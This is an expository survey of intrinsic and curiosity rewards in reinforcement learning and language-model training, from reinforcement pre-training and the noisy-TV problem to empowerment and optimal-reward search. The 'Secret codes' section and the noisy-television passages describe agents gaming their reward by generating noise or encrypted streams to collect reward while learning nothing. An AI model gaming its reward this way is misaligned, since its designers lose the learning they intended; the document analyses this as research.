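Some researchers combine the two signals by rewarding a model for reasoning that helps it predict ordinary text. This would give reward training almost unlimited material, because it would no longer need problems with known answers. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model reasons about a passage and then predicts the next token, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers skipped tokens that were easy to guess. On the hardest tokens in a set of competition mathematics, the original model, without reasoning, was right 20.4 per cent of the time, and the trained model 23.8 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9 to 71.1 per cent. Although the paper calls the method pre-training, the experiment started with a model already trained to reason and used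 only 4,428 problems and their solutions.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, give credit for partial improvements. The model writes a thought before the next token, and the reward is

log P(next token | text, thought) − log P(next token | text)

This is like the first part of the reward for Sakana's teacher, except that the same model generates the explanation and uses it. The reward is negative if the thought makes the token less likely. The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, so the model can't easily gain reward by getting worse at predicting without a thought. On average, the reward equals the reduction in code length from the thought.

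This reward raised the average score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9. After all three versions had the same further training, the rewarded model scored 42.5, the ordinarily trained model 39.9 and the original 39.3, so about half of the advantage remained. A model with 12 billion parameters improved from 42.8 to 61.3. Some of that gain may come from learning how to answer tests, because the original model had scored at chance on one four-option science test. After both versions had further training, the rewarded model led by about five points in mathematics, and its lead in science depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

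Both experiments began with models that had already learned a great deal by prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe their method as part of the last phase of pretraining, and they applied it to only one token in each document. Most tokens also take little reasoning to predict. *LoopRPT* (2026), a successor, identifies the problem as sparse feedback dominated by easy cases. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) instead has the model reason about the whole next segment of a text, which gives it more to work out. But a model can still predict what an author wrote without finding out whether it is true.

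*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the original text is always the best continuation. A stronger, fully trained model compares the next 128 tokens of a document with a rewritten version and with the new model's own attempts, and rewards the best. The new model's attempts are poor at first, so it learns mainly from the original and the rewrite. The method improved the quality and safety of the new model's writing even when training started from random parameters. With a model that had already learned from text, it improved factual accuracy by 36 per cent and safety by 18.5 per cent relative to ordinary training. This method comes closer than the others to using reward from the start, but the judge's standards came from text prediction and later training, so the new model still depends on them indirectly.

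## Can curiosity be made into a reward, and what has it achieved?

A language model learns to predict whatever text its developers supply, while a scientist also chooses what to observe next. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber argues that a learning machine should choose its observations too, as a baby chooses its toys. Curiosity rewards are meant to guide that choice. An agent receives them for reaching something new, surprising or instructive, whether or not it helps with a set task.

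### Four curiosity rewards

The simplest curiosity reward is for novelty. Each time an agent visits state *s*, it earns 1/n(s), or sometimes 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits so far, including the current one. With the square root, an agent in a maze earns 1 on its first visit to a square, about 0.71 on the second and 0.1 on the hundredth. When the observations are images, an agent rarely sees the same one twice, which makes exact counts useless, so programs estimate how familiar an image is. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, points out that a count records how often an agent has met something, which may differ from how well the agent knows it.

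A second reward is for prediction error. The agent has a model, with parameters θ, that predicts the next state *s′* from the current state *s* and action *a*, and the reward is

−log p(s′ | s, a; θ)

This is the same prediction error that a base model is trained to reduce, but a curious agent looks for places where it is large.

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If the agent gave each hypothesis *h* a probability P(h) before the observation and Q(h) after it, the reward in bits is

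Σ Q(h) · log₂ [ Q(h) / P(h) ]

An agent that thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked gains one bit of information by trying the handle. It gains none by tossing a coin it knows to be fair, although every toss surprises it by one bit.

Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's predictions. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives the formula for a single observation:

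log p(s′ | s, a; θ_new) − log p(s′ | s, a; θ_old)

Schmidhuber's compression progress applies the same idea to everything the agent has ever observed. If C(p, h) is the number of bits that a compression program *p* needs to store the history *h*, then replacing the old program with a better one earns

C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Discovering Newton's law of gravity would have earned a very large reward, because a short formula replaced long records of falling objects. Schmidhuber recalls grinning at himself in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling, and he thinks the same drive explains much of art, music and humour. On this theory, a song is most enjoyable while the listener is still discovering its pattern.

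### The noisy screen

Suppose an agent can watch a screen of random noise or work on a puzzle. Nobody can learn to predict the noise, so the agent's prediction error there stays at 1.0. Its error on the puzzle falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after some practice.

| | Error before | Error after | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
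| Puzzle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8, then 0.6 | 0.2 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers watching random noise to working on a solvable puzzle, and this preference grows as it learns about the puzzle. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Rewards based on exact visit counts have the same problem, because every frame of noise is new. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets reward only from the puzzle, and only until the puzzle is solved. It also gets no reward in a dark room, where it has nothing to learn because it can already predict everything.

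Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1990, noticed this problem, and switched to rewarding improvement in prediction in 1991. Improvement is much harder to measure, because the old and new models have to predict the same observations. Otherwise an agent could turn from the noise to a blank wall, watch its error drop from 1.0 to 0, and collect a reward for learning nothing. Language models can learn from their context without changing their parameters, but *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows that learning progress generally can't be calculated from their ordinary prediction errors. Those errors concern only what comes next, so they don't compare predictions of the same observations before and after learning.

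Error can also be a poor measure of learning. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that a model's error may stay level, or even rise, while the model is still changing in useful ways. The paper instead measures changes in the model's parameters.

It is also difficult to tell noise from a pattern that is too hard for the learner. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program generates all of them. An agent with such a learner would lose interest in π as quickly as in the noisy screen. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress is a good sign of future progress. They prove that, under their assumptions, expected future progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was, and their experiments with three kinds of simple computing system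 support this. That would justify an agent giving up on a problem after a long time without success, though it would sometimes be wrong to do so.

### Exploring Doom and Super Mario

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues thought learning progress was impractical to compute. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), they therefore kept the reward for prediction error but changed what the agent had to predict. They pointed out that an agent can't predict how leaves will move and doesn't need to, an example LeCun also used later.

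They first trained a network to look at two successive images and guess which action the agent had taken between them. This network has to represent whatever the agent's actions affect, but has no reason to represent the leaves. Call its summary of an image φ. A second network predicts the next summary from the present one and the action, and the reward is proportional to

‖ predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²

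They tested it in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms from the game *Doom*. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise, and started about 270 steps from the vest by the best route.

| Learning method | Curiosity reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | None | 0% |
| TRPO | None | 26.0% |
| TRPO | Information gain | 46.1% |
| A3C | Prediction error in learned features | 100% |

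Curiosity helped with both learning methods, but the table doesn't show which of the two curiosity rewards is better, because they were paired with different methods. Pathak and colleagues also replaced 40 per cent of each image with white noise. Their agent still found the vest every time, while an agent that had to predict the raw pixels did much worse.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30 per cent of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying confined it to scenery it already knew. It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Because the agent never saw anything beyond the pit, it had no reward from which to learn the sequence, so curiosity had only delayed the problem of the twenty-room maze.

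Pathak and colleagues then moved this agent to new levels, which is a test of transfer. The figures are average distances:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| The same, then trained further on the new level | 466 | 97 |
| Trained only on the new level, for as long as that further training | 400 | 12 |
| Trained only on the new level, for longer than both stages together | 456 | 42 |

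Experience of level 1 clearly helped the agent on level 3, which looks similar. On level 2, which has a different colour scheme, the agent was nearly helpless until it had trained there, and its final advantage over the agent with the longest training was too small to be reliable. Further training on level 3 eroded the agent's skills. It had reached a point it could not pass, and everything before that point had become familiar, so it received almost no reward. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

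### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the task reward from 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and trained agents with prediction error as the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can stand in for the task reward. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will score well.

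With the features that Pathak and colleagues had used, the curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, each brick the agent removes makes the pattern less familiar, and losing brings back the original wall, which the agent knows well. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels and some secret rooms. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies became so long that the game software malfunctioned.

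These results are impressive, but scoring more than random play is a low standard, and curious agents fell short of it in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. Burda and colleagues also suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers, who want to keep players interested, reward skill with new scenery and send careless players back to the start. Seeking novelty in such a game is close to trying to win it. Few other activities, whether arithmetic or anything else, reward skill with novelty in this way.

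Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy television in a maze with a reward at the far end. Without the television, agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while curious agents usually did. When the researchers added a television and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, even with the features designed to ignore irrelevant noise. Those features keep whatever the agent's actions affect, and the agent was now causing the noise.

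### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known success of curiosity came in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player has to collect keys and avoid traps across many rooms, with long stretches between rewards. Later in the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), avoided the noise by giving the agent a question that always has a definite answer. They set up a neural network *f* with random parameters and never trained it. A second network, *g*, learned to imitate its output on the images the agent saw, and the reward for an image *x* was the remaining error:

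‖ g(x) − f(x) ‖²

The error is small for images like those the agent has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones. Since *f* always gives the same output for the same image, chance events in the game do not make that output unpredictable.

The agents in this table all received the game's own score, and two groups also had a curiosity reward.

| Game | Score only | Score and next-state prediction error | Score and random network | Average human |
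|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded for ordinary prediction error did worse than one with no curiosity reward, because randomness attracted it, as with the noisy television. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's last action at random moments, so an agent standing in a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. It therefore spent its time going back and forth between two rooms.

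The random-network agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even when trained without the game's score, it found more than half of them, and one run found 21. But it trained on nearly two billion frames, about a year of continuous play, and it seldom completed the level. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four single-use keys, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut. The agent had too little incentive to save its keys. Burda and colleagues conclude that their reward works for local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that span a whole level.

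Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a rolling skull. Burda and colleagues suggest this might be because dangerous situations are hard to reach, so the agent had encountered them less often than safer ones.

The method is also poor evidence that curiosity brings understanding. Its predictor learns to copy a random network, whose output doesn't encode the rules of the game, so what it learns is useful only for recognising unfamiliar observations. Any knowledge of traps and keys is in the agent's policy. Baldassarre describes a fairer test with two phases, in which an agent first learns freely and then has to solve tasks it did not know about beforehand. Pathak and colleagues ran a small version in *Doom*. An agent that had explored one map out of curiosity later learned to find a vest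 on a different map faster than an agent starting from scratch.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models trained on verifiable rewards tend to settle on a few ways of solving problems, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured. Since 2025, several groups have tried to prevent this with curiosity bonuses.

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses two curiosity bonuses. One depends on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model found its own answer. If the model gave every word a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gave every word one quarter, it is 4. The paper's analysis shows that this bonus penalises confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers. The other bonus is larger where several networks disagree in their estimates of how much reward the model will earn. The paper connects this bonus mathematically to the older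 reward for rarely visited states. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead gives extra credit at points where the model was undecided between several next words, and reports large gains when the model has many attempts at each problem.

In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) reward sets of answers for being accurate as a group and using different strategies. They say this improves generalisation, but their evidence is a higher pass@k. A model that spreads 100 attempts over ten methods instead of two will often solve more problems without having learned anything new. Higher pass@k therefore shows better exploration, but it is weak evidence of transfer unless the test problems differ in kind from the training problems.

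*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does test a model on a different kind of problem, using puzzles for training and mathematics for testing. Its novelty bonus goes only to correct answers. The bonus depends on how improbable an answer's 100 least expected words are under a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, compared with other correct answers to the same problem. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the ordinary reward teaches the model nothing, but the bonus still favours the more unusual ones. When the bonus was added, with the same data and number of training steps, the model did somewhat less direct calculating and checking, and regained the ability to try an approach and abandon it. So the bonus affected reasoning that carried over to a new subject, although mainly by preserving a habit that reward training would have suppressed. It can't help with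 a problem the model never solves, because wrong answers earn no bonus.

Curiosity can also guide a model that keeps training while it works on a single hard problem. In *CURIO* (2026), a small network learns to predict how the model's internal activity changes from one token to the next, and its errors supply a bonus that shrinks as the work goes on. This method did better than training on the task reward alone for several mathematical and noise-removal problems. The model's programs were also more varied in structure. *CURIO* describes both prediction error and varied code as proxies, and says that further controls are needed to show that the model was exploring different ideas.

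Most of these bonuses are only loosely related to the original idea. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds four ingredients in the older research: a model that predicts the environment, continual updates to that model, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen to obtain the reward. A bonus for unlikely words needs no model of the environment and rewards those words whether or not anything improves. Such a bonus may still be useful, but its success or failure is weak evidence of what a reward for learning would do.

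Language-model agents also seem to need more curiosity about their surroundings. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) compared models trained on tasks in phone-style apps, at a computer's command line and in software repair. Each model was most inclined to investigate its surroundings in the kind of task it had trained on, and this curiosity did not transfer to the other kinds. Broader training led a model to try a wider range of solutions but made it somewhat less likely to succeed on a single attempt. Training on more varied tasks may therefore provide some of the benefit researchers hope to get from a curiosity bonus. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar result: reward training on a mixture of puzzles improved pass@k on a reasoning task the model had not practised.

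### Wanting to know something in particular

*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) argues that intrinsic rewards produce behaviour quite unlike curiosity. In its example, a person who sees part of a word on a mug will turn the mug to read the rest. An agent rewarded for reaching a puzzling situation learns to go back to that situation, so it would keep staring at the same side of the mug.

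Psychologists distinguish specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, from a general appetite for stimulation. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, identify these properties in research on people and animals:

- It is directed at something the learner knows that it does not know.
- It ends when the learner finds the answer.
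- Learners seek out situations that will make them curious, as when someone buys another detective novel.
- It is temporary.
- Successive questions add up to coherent long-term learning.

The objection is strongest against prediction error, which can reward an agent forever for returning to the same unanswerable question. The reward for learning progress stops once the agent has learned what it can, so it partly satisfies the second property. But the agent may keep returning until training lowers its estimate of the reward there. The formula also gives it no guidance on where to look for an answer.

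Ady and colleagues offer a partial remedy in a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Visiting the central square raises a question, and the answer is in a randomly chosen square near the top. The agent keeps two tables of values. A temporary one leads it straight to the answer and is then discarded, while a permanent one gradually builds up value at the square where questions arise. Over 5,000 steps, the agent learned to head for the central square without developing a lasting preference for the places where it had found answers. The grid gave no reward. The design reproduces the first three properties, but the researchers had programmed in both the questions and the locations of the answers, whereas a curious agent would have to notice for itself that something was missing.

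Information gain can provide some of the missing direction if the agent has definite hypotheses. Suppose it assigns equal probability to four words that might be on the far side of a mug. Turning the mug gains it two bits, while staring at the near side or turning the mug a second time gains nothing. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe human curiosity in much the same way, as listing possible explanations and then acting to tell them apart. Thinking of the explanations is the hard part, and language models have an advantage at it over the agents of 2018. The agents that Frieder entered in the ARC-AGI-3 competition kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a phone assistant that looks up information when its uncertainty about how an unfamiliar app works is high, and writes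 a reference card for next time. That is close to wanting to know something in particular, but the uncertainty triggers a lookup rather than serving as a reward.

### Secret codes

At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for an AI, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live. In the questions afterwards, the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something that would earn the AI far more reward. Yudkowsky (2016) described the exchange in his Stanford talk *The AI Alignment Problem*.

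The AI could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a random key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key. Until then, the stream looks like noise. Suppose the stream is a million bits long, the key is 256 bits and the decoding program is a few thousand. Once the AI has the key, its record of the stream shrinks from a million bits to a few thousand, and it earns a reward of over 990,000 bits. It can repeat this with a new key as often as it likes, and learn nothing except the keys. Few scientific discoveries would earn as much reward. The agent with the television remote had already found a cruder version of this trick when it generated noise to surprise itself. Rewarding learning progress prevents that version, because pure noise can't be learned, but it still rewards the encrypted stream, which becomes predictable once the key is revealed.

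*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines a similar objection from Steve Rayhawk, with a random-number generator in place of the cipher. The reward depends on how the agent counts computing time. If it ignores computing time, the trick earns almost nothing, because the agent can store the first 256 bits or so of the encrypted stream, along with a program that tries every possible key until one reproduces them. That description is already about as short as one containing the key, so learning the key barely shortens it.

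Schmidhuber also proposed a cost that includes time, in which halving the running time is worth one bit:

cost = length of program + log₂(running time)

Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys adds at least 256 bits to this total. Looks calculates that the reward for learning the key is then only about the logarithm of the key's length. This seems too low, because it leaves out the stored bits that the search needs for comparison. Including them makes the reward roughly the length of the key, or about 250 bits. That is still tiny compared with a million, and a longer stream would not increase it.

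But no real agent could run such a search, and Looks accepts that compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power. An agent that can only store the stream as it stands would still see its records shrink by nearly a million bits. The trick is also no longer far-fetched, since an agent that can write programs could do it in a few lines of code.

Refusing to count progress on data that the agent produced itself would also exclude experiments. Looks proposes weighting the data instead, so that compressing encrypted streams earns nothing while compressing books or pictures of faces earns a lot. People's curiosity may work this way, since they find faces and other people's affairs far more interesting than random numbers. But the weights bring back much of what curiosity was supposed to replace, because someone has to decide in advance which data are worth understanding, and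 in a new field of science nobody yet knows. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that in curiosity methods generally, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress.

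## What other inner rewards are there, and how could one choose among them?

Curiosity rewards depend on what an agent learns. Designers can also reward an agent for having influence over what happens next, or for keeping its experience close to what it expects. Someone still has to choose the reward, so some researchers automate the search for a good inner reward, comparing candidates by an outer measure of success.

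### Influence measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. For one move from state *s*, the formula is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, the number of bits that someone who sees only S′ would learn about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do from *s*, regardless of what it actually does.

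Suppose an agent on a large grid can move north, south, east or west. Away from the walls, the four moves lead to four different squares, so the result identifies the move and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, and both leave the agent where it is. That leaves three distinct results, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The agent reaches this maximum by choosing each blocked move half as often as each open one. If it chose all four equally often, the result would carry only 1.5 bits.

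| | Squares reachable in one move | Empowerment | Squares reachable in two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore leave the corner. It would also be unlikely to get stuck watching the noisy television. A button that switches to a random channel gives the agent at most one bit of influence, because the picture shows at most whether the agent pressed the button. A remote control with eight working channel buttons gives three bits.

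But the formula gives three bits for eight dull channels as well as for eight interesting ones. Baldassarre points out that empowerment measures a property of the environment or of the agent's actions, not the agent's knowledge. An agent could therefore stay in a well-connected spot forever, collecting reward and learning nothing more. Empowerment also takes a lot of computation. With four moves available, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves, and the agent needs a world model to predict where each one leads.

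### Avoiding surprise, and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that living things act to avoid surprise. The surprise of an observation *o* is −log P(o), the same quantity as a language model's prediction error. An agent usually can't calculate it directly, because that would mean adding up every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. It can instead minimise a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, sets out the formula, which in outline is

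free energy = −log P(o) + D

D is zero or more, and measures how far the agent's beliefs about the hidden causes are from the best beliefs its model allows. The agent can reduce D by improving its beliefs, and reduce the surprise by acting so that it observes something more probable.

Critics object that such an agent would shut itself in a dark, silent room, where it could predict everything, and starve. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model, and that an animal's model assigns a high probability to having food and warmth. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed in any hour, an hour with food carries about 0.15 bits of surprise and an hour without food about 3.3, so staying in a dark room without food would be very surprising.

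When planning ahead, these agents choose the plan with the lowest expected surprise minus expected information gain. Suppose the agent could stay in the dark room or look in a cupboard that has an even chance of containing food. Staying has an expected surprise of 3.3 bits. Looking has an expected surprise of 1.7 bits, but the agent gains one bit by finding out what is inside. Subtracting that bit leaves 0.7, so the agent looks.

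The reply answers the objection only if evidence cannot change the agent's expectation of food. An agent that revised this expectation after a week of hunger would no longer find hunger surprising. The expectation therefore works as a reward for eating, and Kiefer accepts that such built-in preferences can function like explicit rewards. The theory can put rewards and curiosity on the same scale, but the designer still has to choose the expectations, just as the designer of an ordinary agent has to choose the reward.

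Kiefer also discusses the maximum occupancy principle, which reverses the usual view that curiosity evolved to help animals find food. Under this principle, an agent tries to take as varied a path through the world as it can for as long as it can, and food matters because death would end the path. Agents built this way explore vigorously and can appear to pursue goals. But part of their reward is for results that are hard to predict from the action, so a television showing static would attract them unless the designer gave that part no weight.

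### People and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures with the way people explore. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older played Crafter, a game like a simplified Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Players find food and water, fight monsters and gather materials. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. The researchers gave the players no goal and showed them no score, but recorded which achievements each player reached.

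They also trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent:

- NovelD rewards an agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations.
- APT rewards an agent for visiting as wide a spread of states as possible.
- A control reward paid directly for achievements.

Adults did better than the NovelD and APT agents on every measure of exploration. NovelD agents did about as well as the children, except that the children covered more of the map. Agents rewarded for achievements reached about as many per life as the adults, but the average adult took only about 2,700 actions. People started with a lifetime's knowledge of trees, tools and hunger, while the agents started with none, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the adults' advantage came from a better inner reward.

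The researchers then calculated three quantities for each player. Entropy was higher the more evenly a player's time was spread over different states. Information gain depended on how often the player had already tried each action in each state, so it is closer to a count of novelty than to the change in beliefs its name suggests. Empowerment was calculated from the player's own record of what each action had done. Among adults, all three were correlated with achievements. Among children, only entropy and empowerment were, perhaps because a child can score highly on information gain by trying many actions that do nothing. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint reporting the same numbers of players, found no link between information gain and achievements in adults either, so the correlation in adults may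 depend on details of the analysis.

Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration and influence a better guide later. Designers could reasonably try this, but the correlation with empowerment is weak evidence that people were seeking influence. The researchers summed empowerment over every state and treated untried actions as having unpredictable results, so a player's total tended to grow with every useful action they discovered. A player who only wanted a better sword would also have scored well. The researchers did not train an agent on empowerment because computing it would have taken too long.

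A more direct test is to see what people choose. Lidayan and colleagues cite an experiment by Brändle and colleagues in which adults played an alchemy game. The players tended to create elements that gave them more possible reactions. In Crafter, the children who most often stated goals aloud, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per life. But this result comes from only ten children, and the more successful players may have had more goals to talk about.

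The APT agents were rewarded for entropy, yet they had lower entropy than the other trained agents. The researchers measured entropy over a short summary of the game, including what the player was facing and carrying, but the agents' reward used their whole view, in which every new arrangement of trees counted as a new state. How well an inner reward works can therefore depend as much on how the agent represents the world as on the reward's formula.

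### Searching for the best inner reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of an inner reward as a search problem. The designer fixes a type of learner, a range of environments and an outer measure of success, called fitness. For each candidate reward *r*, a new agent spends its life learning from *r* alone, and the designer scores that life by its fitness F. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average score across the environments:

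r* = the reward *r* that maximises E[ F(life of an agent that learns from r) ]

Fitness stands for reproductive success in evolution, and the score never enters the agent's own learning.

In one experiment, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, while the box is half-open, before the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards that depended only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life.

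In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues list the best rewards they found for that version. An agent counts as hungry at every step except just after a meal.

| Situation | Best reward overall | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
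| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the first half of its life, an agent rewarded only for eating receives −0.01 at every step, so it has no lasting reason to open boxes. With the best overall reward, a half-open box is worth 0.04 more than any other hungry state, even when the box is empty. The agent therefore plays with the boxes, learns where they are, and is ready to eat as soon as the food appears. It also learns to run back and forth between them. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, longer than the average walk to the other box. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly waits beside one box.

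The amount of play has to be right. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents ate less. In another experiment, drinking did not count towards fitness, but agents could not eat while thirsty. Every reward that beat the best reward based only on eating included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and much larger ones made agents drink so often that they neglected to eat.

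### Why the best reward differs from the goal

An agent with unlimited time and a perfect learning method could maximise fitness if fitness were its reward. Real agents have short lives and limited abilities, and a different reward can compensate for these limits. Singh and colleagues demonstrate this with a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird can see a worm only from the same square, and after each meal a new worm appears in one of the other corridors. The bird plans with a world model learned from experience, but the model doesn't record which corridors the bird has already checked.

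| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating alone | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a bonus for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck because its model keeps predicting food where it found food before. In the best combination of rewards, the weight on untried actions is nearly seven times the weight on eating.

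Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, gave another agent a memory of the corridors it had checked, and it ate about 50% more worms than the agent with the bonus. So the bonus was a partial substitute for memory. They also let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The bonus helped at intermediate limits, but made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, because it could then find a route to the worm from anywhere. They conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

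This supports Silver and colleagues in principle, since a sufficiently powerful agent could learn from one simple reward. It also explains why such a reward so often fails in practice. If the conjecture is right, inner rewards should become less useful for a given task as agents improve. They may still be useful for problems such as scientific research, where results arrive much later than any agent can plan for.

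Singh and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that problem-solving and intrinsic rewards differ only in degree, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to success. Eating contributes at once and playing with an empty box contributes later, but the search selected both rewards for the same reason. Baldassarre distinguishes the two kinds more sharply, by timing. Hunger returns after each meal, while curiosity about a particular fact normally ends for good once the learner knows it. That distinction is useful in animals, but an inner reward found by this kind of search is still a means of solving problems that someone else has set. It will encourage understanding only if understanding improves the outer score.

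### Learning rewards and learning rules

Trying 54,000 rewards for 20,000 steps each in each of 200 sampled worlds takes more than 200 billion steps, so nobody could find a reward for a large system this way. Later researchers replaced the exhaustive search with learning. In 2020 Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, including Singh, trained a neural network to produce the reward, adjusting it to increase agents' success at the task over whole lifetimes of learning. In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, the learned reward led each new agent to search places it had not visited, then return to the goal after finding it. The reward still worked when the researchers rearranged the agents' controls, a change that would have made a copied policy fail.

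A language model can also write the reward as a computer program. In a 2023 system called Eureka, GPT-4 proposed several reward programs for a simulated robot, the system trained the robot on each, and GPT-4 revised the best one after seeing the results. Its rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. Eureka needed a separate measure of success for every task, so it automated writing the rewards that guide a robot towards a goal, but not choosing the goal.

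In 2025 a DeepMind group that included Silver published a method for learning the update rule, which plays the same role as the formula that changes the table in the maze. Many agents learned to play games using a rule represented by a neural network, which was trained to increase the reward they earned. The resulting rule outperformed the best hand-designed rules on Atari games and worked well on games the researchers had not used to develop it. This is strong evidence that ways of learning can transfer between tasks. But the outer measure was still success at the games, and none of these experiments tested whether the agents understood more.

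### Innate drives and the effect of payment

Animals are the best evidence that an outer search can produce an interest in learning. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward. Singh and colleagues describe other experiments in which hungry rats explored instead of eating, or crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places. Two observations count against psychologists' earlier view that animals learned to like exploring because it led to food. The appeal of exploring doesn't fade when food stops following, as a learned liking would, and children start to explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to link exploring with food.

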